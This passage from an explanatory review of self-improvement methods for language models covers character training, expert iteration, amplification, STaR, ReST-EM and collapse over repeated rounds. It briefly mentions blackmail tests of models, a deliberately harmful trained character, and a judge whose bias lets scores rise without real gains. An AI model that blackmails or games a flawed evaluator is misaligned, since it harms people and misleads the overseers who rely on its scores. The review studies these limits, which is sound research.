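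In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested constitution-based training under more direct pressure. They trained three small open models (the students) to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. A stronger model with a description of the character in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the student's ordinary answers were the rejected ones. The preferred answers were context-improved rather than revised, because the stronger model never saw the student's draft. In a second stage, each student wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, then trained on 12,000 of these texts.

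The researchers then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and used a classifier to identify the intended character from the answers. On average, the classifier was right more often for the trained models than for models that had only a description of the character in their prompt. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant.

In another test, the original model wrote an out-of-character first answer, and the trained model continued the conversation. The F1 score of the classifier, which is 1 when the classifier makes no errors, measured how clearly the trained model's answers showed the character.

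| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs, then the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped the models recover from an out-of-character start. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper character change. Practice with long conversations could be part of why the models recovered, since those in the second stage ran to ten turns. The paper reports no loss of general ability except with the harmful character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and 47.9% with the one devoted to human flourishing.

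The classifier mostly detects how a model speaks, and a model can keep a caring tone while giving bad advice. The blackmail tests measure what the model does but don't put it under pressure in the middle of an answer. A stronger test would measure behaviour under that pressure by starting the model partway into a bad decision and checking whether it changes course.

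## Repeating the loop: expert iteration and its limits

A developer who has trained a model on its revisions can repeat the loop with the trained model, whose better drafts may lead to still better revisions. This cycle is a form of expert iteration, in which a slow process improves a model's outputs, training teaches the model to produce them directly, and the slow process then uses the new model. The method comes from board games, where the same network can play with or without the slow process, so researchers could measure how much of the playing strength the network itself had learned.

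### Search and the network that imitates it

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. The expert was a tree search, a program that explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. A neural network, the apprentice, learned to choose the same moves from the position alone. The network then guided the search towards promising moves, which made the next expert stronger.

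The trained network played about as well as its teacher, the plain search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With the network as a guide, the search won 97% of its games against the plain search. After more rounds, apprentices beat the experts of earlier rounds.

According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the cycle improves depends on the expert's lead over the apprentice and how accurately the new apprentice imitates the expert. The lead limits what a round can add, and the accuracy determines how much of that lead the new apprentice gains. In a critique-and-revise loop, the lead is how much revision improves a draft, and progress also depends on how much of that improvement training carries over to first drafts.

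AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the game of Go, gives the clearest measurement of the gap that remains. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one network to produce two things from a position: a probability p for each move and a prediction v of who will win. A search guided by both produced better move probabilities, π. The loss for each position was

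loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p,

plus a penalty on large parameters. The second term works like direct training on revisions, with the position as the prompt and the search left out. The first term uses z, the actual winner of the game, which comes from the rules of Go and not from the network's opinion.

After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning 75% of games, or odds of 3 to 1, so a lead of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1.

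The network still learned a great deal from the search. It started from random play and ended almost level with AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program rated 3,144 that had used search to beat the European champion. Extra time may also explain part of the gap. The search had 5 seconds per move in the rating games, compared with about 0.4 seconds in a shorter training run.

The gap did not stop AlphaGo Zero from improving, because the search kept finding better moves than the network alone. By contrast, a network trained on human experts' moves had targets that never improved. It predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

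### How much has to survive each round

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar cycle, called iterated distillation and amplification, for tasks that have no winner and no answer key. Amplification means using a model many times, usually with a person coordinating, to produce better answers than one call would. Distillation means training the model to give those answers in a single call.

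Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives the example of a model that can't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The model answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person can conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. Distillation would train the model to give that conclusion straight away.

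Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) argue in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that amplification can be very inefficient, as long as it helps at all. If ten copies of a model do 10% better than one copy, they still provide a useful training signal. Whether that improvement is enough depends on how much of it distillation loses.

The formula for the revision gain shows why. If a is the share of right first drafts, f the fix rate and b the break rate, one round changes a to

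new a = a + k × [(1 − a) × f − a × b] − c,

where k is the share of the gain that training passes on and c is any accuracy that training itself destroys. The table starts from the earlier invented example, with half the drafts right, a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 10%, and assumes that both rates stay the same.

| What happens in every round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
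| Training passes on the whole gain | 55.0% | 63.9% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Training passes on half the gain | 52.5% | 59.3% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Training passes on the whole gain but costs 2 points | 53.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| An answer key protects right drafts, and the whole gain passes on | 60.0% | 83.6% | 94.6% | 100% |

If training passes on only half the gain from revision, the loop improves more slowly but reaches the same limit, which supports the claim that amplification only has to help a little. A fixed loss does lower the limit, because improvement stops once the gain from revision is no larger than the loss from training. The last row is too optimistic for real tasks, since errors that survive many rounds are probably harder to fix.

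Christiano and colleagues tested their scheme on five artificial tasks. In one, the model receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and must compute where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. For 20 applications, for example, the amplified system splits the problem into two sets of 10, queries the model on each and combines the answers. A short program, rather than a person, did the splitting.

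The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. The program had to provide only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per task of how to split a question, while training on right answers took tens of millions of examples.

Errors could have compounded enough to ruin this scheme. If the model gets a single step right 99% of the time and each doubling needs two right answers, accuracy after 64 steps would be 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The measured losses were much smaller. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, but at each harder level, that system was only slightly less accurate than the model had been one level below. One likely reason is that scattered errors in the training answers partly cancel out, so the model can learn the underlying rule.

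The experiment also supplied the correct answer whenever the program queried where a single step led. In the discussion under Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a commenter made a similar point about Go. Even bad players eventually finish a game, and the result keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Someone replied, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded, and so more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general.

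Some limits remain no matter how many rounds a developer runs. *Capability amplification* uses the term "obstruction" for a level of ability that amplification can't get past. One of its examples is a group trying to write a textbook on general relativity when each person has only a day and has never seen calculus. No single person has time to understand the theory, so more people and more rounds don't help unless the group can spread that understanding across many people. Amplification also has to preserve what the person wants, and accuracy on artificial tasks doesn't test that.

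### STaR and ReST-EM

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the cycle to language models that write out their reasoning. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered training questions with a few worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers. They fine-tuned the original model on this reasoning, used the fine-tuned model to answer the questions again, and repeated the process until scores stopped rising. They restarted from the original model each time to limit overfitting.

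This version stops improving once the model solves no new training questions, because questions it fails add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a second attempt. When the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked it to write reasoning that led there. If it succeeded, they removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it alone. This trains the model directly on revisions, with the right answer as feedback, except that the model doesn't see its failed draft.

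The table gives accuracy on new questions and, in brackets, the share of training questions that supplied examples. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five-option multiple-choice questions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% (about 0%) | 3.1% (about 0%) |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0% (100%) | 5.8% (100%) |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% (69.7%) | 10.1% (25.0%) |
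| STaR with hints | 72.5% (86.7%) | 10.7% (28.7%) |

First attempts improved on both tests, but hints helped much more on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the training questions to the data, so GPT-J could seldom write reasoning that led to the answer even when given the answer. The GSM8K results took 36 rounds without hints and another 10 with them, and more than 70% of the training questions still contributed no examples to the data.

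Some of the CommonsenseQA data must have been poor, because a model that guesses among five options is right 20% of the time, and the filter keeps its reasoning whenever the guess is correct. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose reasoning merely restated the question. They also tried sampling more randomly to solve more questions without hints, but this produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

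Progress by round is clearest in their experiment on adding whole numbers. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without hints, it hardly improved on one length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps.

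ReST-EM, from Google DeepMind's *Beyond Human Data* (2023), is a simpler version for larger models. In each round, PaLM 2 wrote 32 solutions to every MATH training problem or 64 programs for every problem in APPS, a set of coding exercises. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the model on them. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the solutions, and fitting a model to them.

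Most of the gain in test accuracy on MATH came in the first round, though accuracy on the training problems kept rising with each round. On programming problems, a second round lowered test accuracy.

The mathematics predicts some flattening. If the student learns the filtered data perfectly, its new distribution is p(y|x, right), the old distribution restricted to right answers. If the old model could solve a training problem at all, the student now solves it every time, so filtering again removes nothing.

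A second round helps only because the first left some problems unsolved. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 28% chance of finding at least one solution in 32 attempts. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%, and the problem will probably enter the next training set. The loop can therefore continue as long as training on solved problems helps the model solve others.

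### Which slow procedures fit into a direct answer

STaR and ReST-EM keep the reasoning in the training target. Yu, Xu, Weston and colleagues (2024) removed it in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* and trained a Llama 2 model on final answers alone. They had no answer key, so they used agreement between several outputs to decide which examples to keep. The title uses psychology's terms for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and fast, automatic thought (System 1).

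Training could compress three procedures into direct answers. In the first, the model rephrases a question before answering it. In the second, it rewrites the prompt to leave out irrelevant or biased material before answering. In the third, it judges an answer by several criteria separately and then combines the verdicts. After training, the model's direct answers improved, even though it no longer wrote the intermediate text. Training could not compress step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems.

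This is close to what the argument about missing steps predicts. Rephrasing a question or ignoring a misleading remark changes how the model reads the prompt, which it may be able to do in a fixed number of layers, but each step in a maths problem uses the result of the one before. A developer who repeats the loop should therefore expect first attempts to improve by this route only while the revised answer takes few steps to produce or includes the intermediate steps.

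### Two accounts of the ceiling

When nothing outside the model checks its answers, repeated training can lead to sharpening, where probability concentrates on answers the model already rates highly. Suppose a model answers the coat question with 100 dollars half the time, 96 dollars 30% of the time and 64 dollars 20% of the time. If each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, the share of "100 dollars" rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two, and approaches 100% with further rounds.

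The model has learned no arithmetic from this. If its most common answer had been 96 dollars, the same procedure would have made it wrong every time. Sharpening can therefore raise first-attempt accuracy only to the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, which is roughly the accuracy that majority voting over many samples already achieves.

The other account is that if a model recognises right answers more reliably than it writes them, it can select its better answers and learn from those. Suppose half its answers are right, and as a judge it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right and 15 wrong, so 75% of the training data is right. A model that learned to match this data perfectly would also be right 75% of the time.

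The result of the next round depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random or repeated. If they are random, the judge will again accept 30% of the wrong answers, and the student will reach 90%. If the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, the student already writes only answers the judge accepts, so a second round adds nothing. Errors that come from a mistaken belief are likely to recur, so the gap can close after one or two rounds even though the judge is as good as before.

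The two accounts overlap, since sharpening occurs when the judge favours answers that are already probable under the model. They differ when the judge can check an answer, for example by substituting values into a formula. Such a judge may choose a rare right answer over a common wrong one, and training on its choices can then change which answer the model is most likely to give.

### A second round of SD-Zero

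SD-Zero, in which the reviser scores the drafter's answers token by token, offers a test of both accounts. In the main experiment the reviser stayed frozen, and the drafter stopped improving on problems from its maths training collection after about 400 steps. When He and colleagues then replaced the reviser with the improved model and continued training, accuracy on new problems from the same collection rose by at least 3 more percentage points and was still rising when training ended.

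The earlier plateau suggests that more training with the old reviser would have added little. That leaves two possible explanations for the gain. The new model may have been a better reviser, though its revision gain of 5.3 points, against 5.0 before, is only weak evidence for that. The training loss may also have been holding the drafter back by pulling it towards the old reviser's predictions, which the update replaced with newer ones. The result comes from one update to one model on one set of problems.

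He and colleagues also report that the trained model solved more problems at least once in eight tries, and take this as evidence that SD-Zero does more than sharpen. This result does count against the simplest kind of sharpening, in which rare answers become rarer. But eight tries are too few to show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before training. If its success rate on a problem rises from 5% to 20%, its chance of at least one success in eight tries rises from 34% to 83%, even though it could already solve the problem before training. A comparison over several hundred tries would be more informative.

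Neither account fits SD-Zero exactly, because the reviser didn't have to judge for itself whether each draft was right. It received that result from a check against an answer key, and had to write a better continuation if the draft had failed. The updated reviser needed the same check in the second round. He and colleagues leave tasks without such a check as an open problem.

The reviser doesn't always need updating. Hübotter and colleagues found that a frozen reviser did as well as an updated one while it kept receiving new feedback.

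### Many rounds and the loss of variety

Later work has run the cycle for longer, often without an answer key. *R-Diverse* (2026) examined R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another learns to solve them. The majority vote among the solver's answers replaces the answer key. With Qwen3-4B, the average maths score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth.

*R-Diverse* attributes the collapse to repetition that is hard to see. Problems may differ from others in the same round but repeat those of earlier rounds, or be worded differently but need the same skill. Its method penalises both kinds of repetition, and its score rose in each of five rounds, reaching 52.6. The comparison shows that more varied problems can prevent an early collapse. Five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would last, and the gains outside mathematics were smaller.

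Variety can also disappear because easy problems produce more usable answers. If a model writes 16 answers to each problem and training keeps every right one, a problem it solves 90% of the time supplies about 14 examples and one it solves 10% of the time supplies fewer than two. Training on these examples makes the easy problem even easier. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found this pattern over five rounds with models that read images and text. Hard problems made up a shrinking share of the data, which limited how much the models could improve.

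The self-generated answers in that study were also much shorter than the original ones, and some gave only a conclusion even when the prompt asked for working. Each round of training on such answers teaches the model to skip more of the steps it needs in a first draft. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem reduces the imbalance between easy and hard problems but doesn't help with problems for which the model found no solution.

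*Semantic Voting* (2025) measured variety in translations and summaries after a model had trained on its own outputs. The range of meanings shrank more than the range of words, so counting different words would understate the loss. According to the paper, this probably doesn't matter much in practice, because developers seldom train for many rounds. It suggests sampling more randomly if they want variety. This may be enough for creative writing, but it has a drawback in reasoning tasks, as STaR's experiments with more random sampling showed.

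Without any filter, repeated training can quickly make models worse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) repeatedly trained small models on text they had written together. It kept the total data and computing fixed while dividing the data among different numbers of models. A single model predicted text best at the start, when all the data was original, but then got worse fastest. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, and the best number was higher over twenty. The models trained on their text without correcting it, so the experiment is better evidence about losing variety than about learning from revisions.

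A reviser that judges its own work can drift in a different way. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists flawed evaluators among the main limits of these systems, along with forgetting and the loss of new information in the training data. Suppose the judge scores longer answers slightly higher, and each revision is 10% longer than the last. After ten rounds the answers are about 2.6 times as long, and the scores may have risen every round without any gain in quality.

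A model told to find a fault can also keep changing an answer after the real faults are gone, as happened with the fourth critique of the grocery-store answer in Constitutional AI. Training on many rounds of such revisions would teach the needless changes along with the earlier improvements.

### What a better drafter leaves for the reviser

Repeating the loop can remove the advantage of revising, even when every round works. After Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained Phi3-mini on its own corrections, revising added almost nothing, although about 60% of the model's answers were still wrong. The model was no better at finding or correcting these errors on a second try than on the first.

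SD-Zero's final model, by contrast, still gained from revising after its first answers had improved. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but the obvious difference is that SD-Zero's reviser knew which drafts were wrong. If knowing this keeps the reviser from making correct drafts wrong, revising will still help as long as the model can fix any of its errors.

Search in Go has a stronger advantage because a better network improves the search, which can focus on more promising moves and evaluate the resulting positions more accurately. A language model's reviser may improve in the same way when the task has an easy check, such as running a program. When the reviser only rereads the draft, a better drafter may make the draft more convincing and its remaining errors harder to notice.

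Each round therefore needs information the drafter has not already learned, such as a test result, a fact from a user or a correct answer a longer search has just found. New prompts can also supply it if they are too hard for the drafter but close enough to its current ability for the slow process to succeed. In STaR's addition experiment, Zelikman and colleagues introduced longer sums around the twentieth round while keeping the number of training examples the same. Accuracy on the original lengths improved quickly, and the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had not been trained on, though training became less stable.
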